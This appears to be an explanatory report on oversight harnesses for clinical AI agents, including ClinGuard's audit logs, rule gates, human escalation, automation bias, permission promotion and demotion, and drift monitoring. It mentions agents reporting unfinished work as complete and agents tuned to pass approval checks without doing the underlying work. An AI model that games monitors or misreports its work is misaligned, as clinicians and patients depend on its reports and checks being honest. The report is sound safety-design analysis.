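Every verdict goes into a log, along with the evidence, the rules applied and their versions. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

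hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the content of entry n and H is the hash function. If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. An administrator with enough access could still delete the latest entries or replace the whole chain. The Duke team therefore also requires the hospital to publish the newest hash to an outside party at intervals, keep the log on storage that doesn't allow overwriting, and give its oversight staff a separate copy. These measures make tampering detectable but don't prevent it.

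If ClinGuard can't verify a rule's version or write to the log, it approves nothing. This is the right default for a drug order, but a fault in the harness also stops the reminders, so a hospital would need a plan for doing the work by hand.

### What the bench tests measured

The Duke team first tested speed by running the system on one workstation with 1 to 32 simulated users, for five minutes at each level. It handled up to 66 transactions a minute without a failure. A typical transaction took 24 to 28 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model, GPT-5.4 mini. The checks and other governance stages took about a tenth of a second, or 0.74% to 0.98% of the total. In a separate test that imitated the rush at nursing shift changes, these stages averaged 4.03% of the total, although the typical delay was still under a tenth of a second.

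Unlike the tiered AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested, coded checks are fast enough to run before every action, even during a phone call. The language model calls in ClinGuard cost about four cents a transaction, partly because each "revise" verdict can lead to another attempt.

The second test measured whether the gates catch faults. The team froze 200 proposals for synthetic patients and 100 based on real, de-identified hospital records. They made five faulty copies of each, giving 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 500 in the hospital set. A fault counted as intercepted only if the relevant check fired on the faulty copy and not on the original.

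| Fault | Synthetic patients | Real records |
|---|---|---|
| Required document or step missing | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| Citation of a policy that doesn't exist | 99.0% | 100% |
| Step taken before its conditions are met | 100% | 100% |
| Proposal based on an old snapshot | 100% | 100% |
| Unfinished work reported as complete | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 91.1% | 87.4% |

The figures in the first row are low mainly because neither set of records contained the preadmission screening form, so the check for missing documents had already fired on every original proposal. The Duke team reports that the added fault still made the verdict stricter, from "revise" to a hard block, in 95% of the synthetic cases and 91% of the real ones. But if the check had fired on every original, none of these faults should have counted as intercepted under the strict definition. The team doesn't explain how 56.5% did,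 so that figure is hard to interpret.

In the other four rows, the gates caught 1,198 of 1,200 faults, but the Duke team derived those faults from the system's own rules. For example, the gates check for old snapshots, and the test supplied proposals with old snapshots. The result shows that the code applies its rules reliably, but not how many of a real hospital's mistakes those rules would cover. The team acknowledges this and plans to collect naturally occurring faults in a later trial.

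The tests provide even less evidence about work that the harness wrongly blocks. All 674 transactions in the main speed test ended in a veto or an escalation rather than approval, although most went through two or three rounds of revision, which fixed 1,361 problems. About a fifth of the escalations involved a hard block, and most of the others arose from less serious doubts about whether a claim had proper support. The records lacked insurance details, contact information and screening forms, so a hospital with more complete records would presumably see some approvals.

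There is some evidence that individual checks don't fire at random. On the 200 original synthetic proposals, three of the checks never fired, and the check for invented policies fired twice, both times because the agent had produced a malformed reference. But a case manager cares about how many sound referrals get through all five gates, and the tests can't provide an estimate because they contain no approved referrals. The tests also didn't exercise the check for required signatures, because none of the proposals needed one.

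### Fixed menus of actions

ClinGuard lets an agent propose a step and then checks it. A stricter approach limits what the agent can propose. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, June 2026), by a team based mainly at a hospital in Yangzhou, China, describes such a design. A hospital would register each permitted "skill", a defined task such as estimating bone density from a CT scan or giving advice on exercise. A card for each skill lists the patients it suits, the inputs it accepts, the evidence behind it, the situations that rule it out and the person who must review its output.

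Fixed pathways determine when the agent may use each skill. In the osteoporosis example, a routine CT scan leads to a risk estimate. Low-risk patients may get education, while high-risk patients also go through diagnostic support and a fuller risk assessment. A clinician then confirms, changes or rejects the proposed treatment. The agent can suggest the next step, but the pathway stops if it doesn't include that step or if an input isn't registered. The software would also block analysis of a scan whose settings fall outside the range in which the hospital validated the skill.

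This design addresses a problem that ClinGuard's bench tests didn't cover, that two sound tools can be unsafe together. One might measure risk over five years while the next assumes ten, or they might use different units. Xu, Bao and colleagues would therefore require separate validation for each combination of skills, and a new version number whenever someone changes a model, prompt or rule. They present the harness as an architectural specification, with no data, code or deployment, so it provides no evidence on whether staff could keep these cards up to date or how often patients would fall outside the map.

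Developers can restrict an agent's speech in the same way. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a voice agent built for debt collection in Thailand, where the law controls what a collector may say and to whom. The model can only choose sentences from an approved catalogue, which has 57 in a typical deployment, and ordinary software fills in details such as the amount owed. The agent cannot make a prohibited threat because the catalogue contains none.

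The model can still pick the wrong sentence. After training, it passed 40 of 43 test scenarios, up from 15. The same approach could work for appointment reminders, but it would be a poor fit for follow-up calls after surgery, where patients ask questions that nobody has prepared an answer for.

### What rules cannot catch

Code can apply a rule correctly to wrong information. ClinGuard's second gate checks that a claim has a source but not that the source is correct. The London patient's false diabetes diagnosis would have passed this gate, and the log would then have preserved the error. Contact rules have the same weakness. If a patient's old phone number now belongs to someone else, the system can follow the rules on consent, hours and number of contacts and still tell a stranger about the appointment.

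Requiring a second source would catch some of these errors. For example, before inviting someone to diabetic eye screening, the harness could check for a blood test or prescription that supports the diagnosis. Such checks are easy to add for a few well-known problems, but someone has to anticipate each one.

Missing rules are harder to find. If ClinGuard's pathways don't cover an event, such as a patient leaving against medical advice or a facility withdrawing its acceptance, it sends the event to a person. This works when the event matches no known step, but postponing a heart failure visit by three weeks matches an ordinary rescheduling step, so the harness will approve it unless someone has written a rule setting the latest safe date.

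*ClinGuard* requires each rule to pass three sets of tests before it can block anything: cases it must catch, cases it must let through and cases it must report as undetermined. These tests can find errors in existing rules but can't show that a rule is missing.

In the debt-collection system, software could check only 8 of the 35 constraints in a typical specification. The other 27 were ordinary sentences in the model's instructions. When Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues audited the specification, they found 11 defects, including 3 that could not show up in their own test scores. The training examples and the tests both came from that specification, so the agent could follow a faulty procedure and still get full marks. ClinGuard's fault tests carry a similar risk because they come from its own gates.

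Even a sound rule is hard to apply when it depends on free text. One of ClinGuard's rules depends on whether a patient's circulation is unstable. Where possible, the software uses measurements, such as average blood pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. If the measurements are missing, it may use a small language model or a keyword search to get a suggested answer from the notes, with a confidence score. If the score is below the cutoff, the software treats the answer as unknown and doesn't approve the action.

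The arrangement is careful, but it brings back the uncertainty that fixed rules were supposed to remove. The Duke team also hasn't yet calibrated the confidence cutoffs on a hospital's own data.

Rules also need upkeep. ClinGuard's design gives each rule an owner and a version number, but a hospital has to pay someone to review them. The November change to the opt-out rules would have required a new consent check within eight weeks of the FCC's vote.

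### Getting permission to write

A harness also needs a way to carry out the actions it approves. Health-record vendors broadly support a standard way for outside software to read data, but writing data is much more restricted. According to *ClinGuard*, placing orders, creating tasks and sending referrals often requires a separate contract, and some vendors allow these actions only through their own app platforms, each with its own certification process. The Duke team has specified connectors that write to commercial health records but hasn't built them.

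Without write access, staff would have to copy each approved action into the record by hand, which would lose much of the time the agent saves. A hospital could instead use an agent that clicks through the ordinary screens, like those in HealthAdminBench. But the agent would work through a user account, which may allow far more than the approved action. The hospital would have to create accounts with very narrow permissions to get the protection a connector provides.

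Even reading records can fail, because hospitals use different versions of the data standard, fill in different fields and keep some documents outside the main record. If screening forms arrive by fax and staff store them where the harness can't read them, it will stop every nursing-home referral for lack of a form the hospital already has. The Duke team therefore recommends checking which prerequisites the software can read before a new hospital switches anything on.

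A harness can also control only the actions that pass through it. If the record vendor's own agent books visits and sends messages inside the record system, those actions may bypass the hospital's separate harness, and its count toward the limit of three messages a week will be wrong.

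## Handing decisions to people

Escalation needs to be designed as carefully as the rules that trigger it. When a harness escalates an action, the person responsible for the decision may be in clinic, on leave or 60 messages behind. The notice can go to the wrong inbox, omit a fact needed for the decision or sit unread until an answer is no longer useful. Someone may also approve the action promptly without reading the notice.

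### What the reviewer needs

Suppose an agent wants to postpone a heart failure follow-up by three weeks. A message that says only "Approve new date?" would count as an escalation, but a nurse couldn't judge it without searching the record. A usable handoff would look more like this:

| Part of the handoff | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Move the visit from June 9 to June 30 |
| Evidence | Patient left hospital four days ago; no weight recorded since; links to the discharge note and the patient's message |
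| Reason for escalation | The new date is later than the limit the cardiologist set |
| Deadline | 4 p.m. today |
| Owner | The heart failure nurse on duty, by name; a named deputy from 2 p.m. |
| If nobody answers | Keep the June 9 visit and tell the patient |

The reason for escalation shows the reviewer where to look. Here the reviewer only has to check a single date, whereas an atypical patient would require reviewing the whole case. The links matter because a summary can mislead. Pan and colleagues describe a fluent AI summary that leaves out a recent medication change, and a doctor who reads only the summary can't notice the omission.

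Giving each request a named owner prevents a common failure of shared inboxes, where requests go unanswered because no particular person is responsible for them. Hospitals also have to choose a fallback for each type of action, in case nobody answers in time. For a request to postpone an appointment, keeping the original time is a safe fallback. If a patient mentions chest pain, no fallback that involves waiting is safe, so the agent should immediately direct the patient to emergency help and alert staff.

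The reviewer's answer also has to be useful to the agent. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compares responses to the first error in an AI's series of clinical decisions. With no intervention, the AI resolved the error by the next checkpoint in 24% of cases. A bare rejection did about as well, at 16% to 32% across three sets of cases, while a structured correction resolved 67% to 79%. A reject button that doesn't let the reviewer give a reason can still stop a bad action, but it probably won't help the agent choose a better one.

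However, new potential harm followed 28% to 33% of the structured corrections, compared with 16% to 25% of the bare rejections. A harness should therefore run all its checks again on a corrected proposal.

### Acting on silence

Singh and colleagues would use review with default for a standard drug increase, letting it go ahead if the clinician doesn't answer in time. They don't suggest how long the clinician should have.

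The argument for this is that waiting also does harm, and doctors are slow to step up treatment, which researchers call therapeutic inertia. In 2006 Okonofua and colleagues studied 7,253 American patients with high blood pressure and found that doctors stepped up treatment at only 13.1% of the visits where the reading was too high. Khunti and colleagues reported in 2013 that British patients with type 2 diabetes who took one oral drug and had an HbA1c of 8% or more waited a median of 1.6 years for a second drug. Some of those delays were sensible, since a patient may be frail or refuse another pill, but probably not most of them. A harness that waits for explicit approval will probably run into the same inertia.

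An invented example shows the effect of the default. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 dose increases, 50 of them wrong. Clinicians answer 60% of the notices in time. Among those, they approve all the correct changes and stop a third of the wrong ones.

| If the clinician doesn't answer | Correct changes on time | Correct changes delayed | Wrong changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change waits | 570 | 380 | 20 |
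| A second clinician gets the notice, then the change waits | 798 | 152 | 28 |
| The change goes ahead | 950 | 0 | 40 |

Compared with waiting, acting on silence gives 380 more patients a correct change on time and 20 more patients a wrong one. It does less harm if a wrong change is less than 19 times as bad as a delayed correct one. That limit depends only on the agent's error rate among the unanswered notices. If 1% of those proposals were wrong instead of 5%, the limit would be 99 times. Acting on silence could make sense for an accurate agent and a mild drug, but Singh and colleagues haven't tested the routing, so nobody knows what the error rate would be.

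The main objection to review with default is that a clinician's silence doesn't show that they reviewed the change. They may not answer because the change looks fine, because the clinic is running late or because the notice never arrived. In Spokane, thousands of orders went into a queue that nobody knew about. With a delivery fault like that, the harness would treat every lost notice as an approval. At a minimum, it should start the countdown only after confirming that the clinician opened the notice.

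The default may also lead clinicians to answer fewer notices, because they know that routine changes will go ahead without a reply. In the example, if the share they answer falls from 60% to 30%, they stop 5 wrong changes instead of 10.

Some wrong changes are also easy to mistake for right ones. A patient's blood pressure may be high because the patient stopped taking the pills, which can't be seen from the readings alone. If the dose doubles and the patient then starts taking the drug again, blood pressure may drop far enough to make the patient faint or fall. A clinician might think to ask about missed pills before approving the change, but nobody asks if it goes through automatically when a timer runs out.

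Responsibility also becomes unclear. Pan and colleagues, whose tiers reserve treatment selection for physicians, hold that an AI output cannot by itself commit a patient to action. They would also divide accountability according to who controls what. By that standard, a hospital that sends a doctor 80 notices a day, each with a four-hour limit, should carry much of the blame for those that expire unanswered. The doctor's name may still be on the prescription, however, and a doctor's failure to respond is unlikely to satisfy a law that requires a human decision.

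Passing unanswered notices to a second clinician achieves 60% of the gain in timely treatment, and no change goes through unseen. It also creates as many as 400 extra notices, which is a real burden. Another option is to let the system act without a reply only when the step is easy to undo, such as booking a blood pressure check, and to leave the dose alone until someone answers. Until a vendor can show a low error rate in live use, either option seems better than changing a drug because nobody replied.

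### Hours of review

Escalation rates that look modest can take up a lot of staff time. If an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day, the harness escalates 20% of them and each takes three minutes to review, the daily workload is

2,000 × 0.20 × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

If a harness escalates 400 of 2,000 actions and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take 20 hours, which is two and a half clinicians working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Most of that time may go on false alarms, meaning escalated actions that were safe to run. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 actions need a person and the harness catches 80 of them. The other 320 escalations are then false alarms. Halving the false alarms while still catching those 80 would leave 240 escalations and 12 hours of work, and the share of escalations that need a person would rise from one in five to one in three.

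The reduction in false alarms has to come from better information, such as a current medication list or a latest acceptable date for each follow-up. A hospital could also loosen its cutoffs, but then some of the 80 actions that the harness correctly sends to people would run unreviewed, along with the 20 it already misses.

Reviewers may also spend less than three minutes on each escalation. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* cites research showing that primary care doctors spend about an hour and a half a day on roughly 150 inbox messages, or about 36 seconds each. At that pace, the 400 reviews would take four hours. A hospital that adds escalations to an already full inbox should probably expect each review to last about 36 seconds.

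Some review work comes from software that produces output nobody asked for. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examines how 75 staff at a New York health system used AI drafts of replies to patients. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had extra drafts to look at with no benefit.

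Clinicians expect agents to replace some of their routine work with supervision. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants expected agents to take over much of the scheduling, documentation and coordination, leaving more time for patients, but they also expected new work monitoring the agent, checking its entries and handling exceptions. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. Another worried about being unable to switch off after a shift while the system kept running.

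Both groups expected to remain responsible. A physician said, "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible." Under review with default, the physician would also be responsible for drug changes they never saw.

The interviews show what clinicians expect of agents, since most of their comments about agents concerned systems they had not used. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers told them all beforehand what an agent is. Experience with simpler tools gives some support to the clinicians' doubts about saving time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts and did not consistently save time, although many felt less burdened.

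### Alert fatigue

False alarms use up people's attention as well as their time. Hospitals have seen this for decades with drug-interaction warnings, which doctors mostly dismiss. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

Doctors who override most alerts may still be paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a doctor may override an alert because it is a duplicate or the case is a known exception. At one large academic medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and 92% of them were judged clinically insignificant in a later review. Dismissing most of them was correct, but about four per admission did matter, and they looked like the rest, so clinicians could easily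 dismiss those too.

The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut alerts by 75%. That would leave about 12 per admission. If the redesign kept all four important alerts, they would make up a third of the total instead of a twelfth. The review reports that clinicians accepted the new version better but gives no figure for missed warnings.

Some evidence suggests that people become less vigilant when they get more alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and compared the nurses at one point in time, so busier wards could explain part of the difference. Reviewers who face 400 escalations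 a day, four fifths of them false alarms, would be in a similar position. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has since produced figures on over-cautious escalation in live use.

### How well people check an AI's work

The assumption that clinicians stop only a third of the wrong changes they see matches the results of a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. They asked 20 practising primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edit them before sending. Four drafts contained a serious error. One gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

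Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient messages missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Five of the 20 doctors caught the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, yet 90% of them said they trusted the AI's performance.

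The study was small and the patients were fictitious. If the same rate held for the harness in the workload example, 80 of the 100 actions that need a person would reach one, and reviewers would stop about 27 of them. A harness has an advantage over the simulation because it can show the reviewer why it escalated a case, whereas the doctors had no hint about which four drafts to worry about.

Other experiments show that wrong advice can make people do badly when they would have done well alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms rated correctly fell when the suggestion was wrong, from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5%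 among very experienced readers.

Training in AI doesn't remove the effect. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice was sound for one group and contained deliberate errors for the other. About 70% consulted it, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

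A harness also relies on people to notice when an agent's performance declines. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that was right 90% of the time in the first ten, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them also judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first judgments did not decline, so the AI's advice was lowering their accuracy. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

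Even in the first block, the participants scored lower with the AI's help than the 90% it would have scored alone, so their review added mistakes. When the AI got worse, they corrected too few of its errors. A real agent's accuracy would probably fall less sharply than from 90% to zero in 40 cases, so the change would be harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to catch such faults, by monitoring results across many patients.

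In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors wrote treatment plans and then revised them after seeing an AI's advice. Their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, with very few harmful edits. However, they relied on the AI most in specialist cases, where they would have had the most trouble spotting its errors. They left their plans unchanged in only 7.5% of those cases, compared with 22.1% of familiar clinic cases.

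A randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied the AI's assessments. A classifier couldn't reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. However, the trial did not test whether doctors would catch planted errors.

These results broadly agree that people do better with good AI advice and worse with bad advice, and that they are poor at telling the two apart. Sending an action from the harness to a person therefore removes only part of the risk, and a hospital needs to measure how much it removes.

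### Keeping reviewers alert

A hospital can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some. It adds fake faulty proposals to the queue, records how many the reviewers stop, and tells them afterwards. Airport security does the same with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Reviewers probably miss faults partly because faults are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced the misses.

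If a hospital planted 20 errors a day among the 400 escalations, reviewers would spend an extra hour a day on them. After a working week, the hospital would have 100 results, enough to estimate a miss rate of about two thirds to within 9 percentage points. The software must prevent planted actions from running, even if a reviewer approves them.

Another common proposal is to add a second reader, but like any checker, a second reader helps only with errors that the first is worse at catching. If two doctors each miss two thirds of errors, 44% of errors get past both, even when their misses are independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that when health systems pair a clinician with an AI, they audit whether the two make mistakes on the same cases.

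In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, asking participants to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer didn't make them more independent of it. When the AI was always wrong, those who judged first ended up at 52% accuracy, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Many apparently gave up a correct judgment when the AI disagreed.

An AI second reader costs little, but it is particularly bad at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI reviewers on clinical notes from which the researchers had removed a fact. Eight of the designs asked for a score or a yes/no answer, and the best of these caught 8.3% of the altered notes while wrongly flagging 6.5% of complete ones, which is little better than chance. When the prompt instead told the model to list the facts in the conversation and look for each one in the note, it caught 36.9%,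 with 6.2% false alarms. An agent that omits a warning or never sends a referral makes the same kind of error, so a reviewer given a checklist should catch more of these errors than one asked generally to look for problems.

An AI reviewer's verdicts can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. In *One note in three* (2026), changing only the instructions to AI reviewers moved the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Before relying on an AI reviewer's verdicts, a hospital would have to calibrate it against cases that people have checked.

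A randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training gives more direct support for using other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. A harness could display a similar rating next to each escalated action with little extra work.

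The last remedy is to limit how much each reviewer has to handle. American laboratory rules have long capped the number of slides that a technician may screen by eye for cervical cancer at 100 a day, and require a second look at a sample of those that seemed normal. A limit on escalations would also protect deadlines, because waiting times rise steeply as a reviewer nears full capacity. A reviewer who takes three minutes a case can handle 20 an hour. If cases arrive at random and review times vary, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to answer:

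T = 1 / (20 − λ) hours

where λ is the number of cases arriving per hour. At 16 an hour, the answer takes 15 minutes on average. At 19 it takes an hour, although the workload has risen by less than a fifth.

A limit on how many cases staff review needs a rule for the cases beyond it. Under review with default, an action goes ahead if nobody reviews it in time, so more actions run unsupervised when staff are busiest. If 400 such cases arrive and staff have time for 300, the other 100 run without review. Once the queue is full, the harness should stop accepting non-urgent proposals and send urgent ones to a backup team.

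## Widening and withdrawing the agent's permissions

Reviewers' time is limited, so a hospital has a strong reason to send them fewer actions as an agent proves reliable. In Singh and colleagues' design, decisions would at first require a clinician, then move to review with default, and finally run alone. These moves would happen as the agent's record grows, it meets more kinds of patients, and its confidence scores become better calibrated. Singh and colleagues list the conditions for making the moves safely among their open problems, so a hospital that adopted the design would have to decide how many good results justify each move and how many bad ones should reverse it.

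### Promotion and demotion in ClinGuard

*ClinGuard* has a more specific scheme with three levels. At level 0, shadow mode, the agent drafts actions on real cases but none take effect. At level 1, a person approves each action before it runs. The Duke team reserves level 2, bounded autonomy, for defined, low-risk administrative actions that pass all the gates. Each permission covers one type of task, under one version of a pathway, in one hospital unit. For example, an agent might send referral packets on its own from a cardiology ward while staff on a surgical ward still approve every packet.

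During shadow mode, the software records what it would have approved, blocked or escalated. The Duke team suggests collecting at least a few hundred cases per pathway and unit, but hasn't validated that number. Clinicians who didn't write the pathway judge a sample that includes extra cases near the cutoff. The pathway's owner then sets the cutoff by weighing false alarms against misses. No packet leaves the hospital during this process, so it can't show how nursing homes or patients would respond.

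To gain wider permissions, the agent needs a stable rate of safety blocks, few reversed actions and work finished on time, though the Duke team gives no figures for these. The team's planned trial would start each unit at level 0 and move it to level 1, where people approve every action that reaches the outside world, so even a successful trial would provide no direct evidence about level 2.

A circuit breaker automatically lowers the agent's permission level. Some of its signals come from single events, such as a failed delivery, a missing acknowledgement, an overdue task or a cluster of vetoes. The software checks these as they arrive, is designed to cut permissions within seconds and can stop an action already under way. Other signals, such as a widening gap between patient groups or a change in the incoming data, appear only across many cases. The software checks for these over a rolling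 window, seven days by default, and they can affect only later actions.

In bench tests, the breaker acted within half a millisecond of its trigger, but the time it takes to notice a problem will matter far more. Demoting an agent also takes staff time. If the breaker moved all of an agent's 2,000 daily actions to level 1 and each approval took three minutes, the reviews would take 100 staff hours a day. Granting permissions by unit helps when the fault is local, but not when it lies in a model that every unit shares.

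Other designs also make it easier to lose permissions than to gain them. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), promotion requires evidence and a recorded human decision, while demotion is automatic. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds cool-down periods so that an agent near the threshold between levels doesn't keep switching back and forth. This imbalance makes sense for most operational work, because withholding a permission usually makes more work for staff, while granting one too early can harm patients.

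### Detecting slow drift

Many faults begin as a small rise in errors that looks like bad luck on any single day. To detect them, *ClinGuard* uses the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The test keeps a running total of how far each day's count exceeds an allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the count on day t and k is the allowance. The alarm sounds when S reaches a limit, h. The Duke team doesn't give any settings, so these numbers are invented. Suppose nursing homes normally fail to acknowledge 4 packets a day, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 6. It sets k at 5, halfway between the two, and h at 8.

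| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacknowledged packets | 4 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Running total, S | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Day 3 has the highest count, but the total falls away over the next two days. The alarm sounds on day 9, after four moderately bad days in a row, none as bad as day 3. If the true average stayed at 4 and the counts varied only by chance, these settings would give a false alarm roughly once every six months. If the average rose to 6, the alarm would take about eight days to sound.

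CUSUM detects only departures from a baseline. If an agent has mishandled calls with Spanish-speaking patients since its first day, those failures are part of the baseline and CUSUM's running total stays near zero. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) raises this problem and recommends comparing the agent's results, where possible, with those for similar patients managed by people.

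### Why near-total agreement raises an alarm

ClinGuard's monitor also measures how much the checker's verdicts vary, using a quantity that *ClinGuard* calls consensus entropy:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of recent proposals that received verdict v, which can be "approve", "revise", "veto" or "escalate". With natural logarithms, a unit where the shares are 90%, 6%, 1% and 3% has an entropy of 0.41. Entropy falls to 0.06 if the checker approves 99% and sends back 1% for revision, and to zero if it approves everything.

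High agreement may mean that the agent has learned the hospital's procedures, which the Duke team expects in a mature unit. It may also mean that an agent tuned to win approvals has learned to write proposals that pass the checks when nobody has done the underlying work, or that a broken checker is approving everything. The alarm therefore sounds when entropy moves well away from the unit's own shadow-mode baseline in either direction, or when approvals reach 100% without a recent change in the hospital's policies.

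Both triggers are crude. Entropy is zero whether the checker approves every proposal or vetoes every one, so someone has to look at the verdicts to tell which happened. The 100% rule will also give false alarms in small units. If a checker normally approves 98% of proposals and reviews 50 a week, it will approve all of them in about 36% of weeks by chance. A more direct test is to plant faulty proposals, as a hospital can do with human reviewers, and count how many the checker stops.

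### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has handled n cases without an error. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still gives a clean run at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the complication's rate, provided there are more than about 30 cases. By the same calculation, an agent that has made no errors in 250 cases could still have an error rate as high as 1.2%. After 1,000 cases without an error, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 3 errors a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions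 a day.

That may be good enough for reminders, but it is weak evidence about rare, severe harm. Suppose an agent seriously harms one patient in every 5,000 actions. It has an 82% chance of completing a 1,000-case trial without seriously harming anyone. At 1,000 actions a day, it would then harm someone about every five days. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) concludes that where failures are rare and severe, a deployment may never collect enough cases, so a clean record shouldn't be grounds for wider autonomy. Jarmak writes about software development, but the same arithmetic applies in a hospital.

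The 3/n figure also assumes that the cases are independent and that someone would have noticed any error. The same 1,000 cases can support much weaker claims:

| What is true of the 1,000 cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| Independent, no errors, every error would have come to light | 0.3% |
| One error | 0.5% |
| No errors found, but checks catch only a third of errors | 0.9% |
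| No errors, 50 cases from each of 20 clinics, correlation of 0.05 within a clinic | about 1% |
| No errors, but only 40 of the patients needed an interpreter | 7.5% for those patients |

The row on missed errors is probably the most important in practice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before concluding anything from a count of zero. In Biro's simulation, doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, so a record that depends on similar reviewers might count for only a third as much as it appears to. In the correlation row, the 1,000 cases come from one clinic and share its data and procedures, so they provide about as much information as 290 independent cases.

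The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. For ClinGuard, splitting 1,000 cases among four units leaves 250 in each and raises the bound from 0.3% to 1.2%. Granting permissions one unit at a time is safer because it doesn't assume that the units are alike, but the agent then takes much longer to qualify in each one.

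### When the model changes

A hospital may replace the agent's model before it has collected enough cases. If a unit places 20 patients a week in nursing homes, collecting 1,000 cases takes almost a year. If the hospital changes models every six months, the unit would collect only about 520 cases per model, enough for a bound of 0.6% at best.

A new model may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well. Jarmak therefore treats a track record as evidence only about the model version, instructions and harness that produced it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise considers it probably infeasible to use data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component to support a reliability claim for a new one. In *ClinGuard*, a new model invalidates the monitoring baseline, and staff must establish another. The gates and rules stay in place,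 so the hospital keeps their protection.

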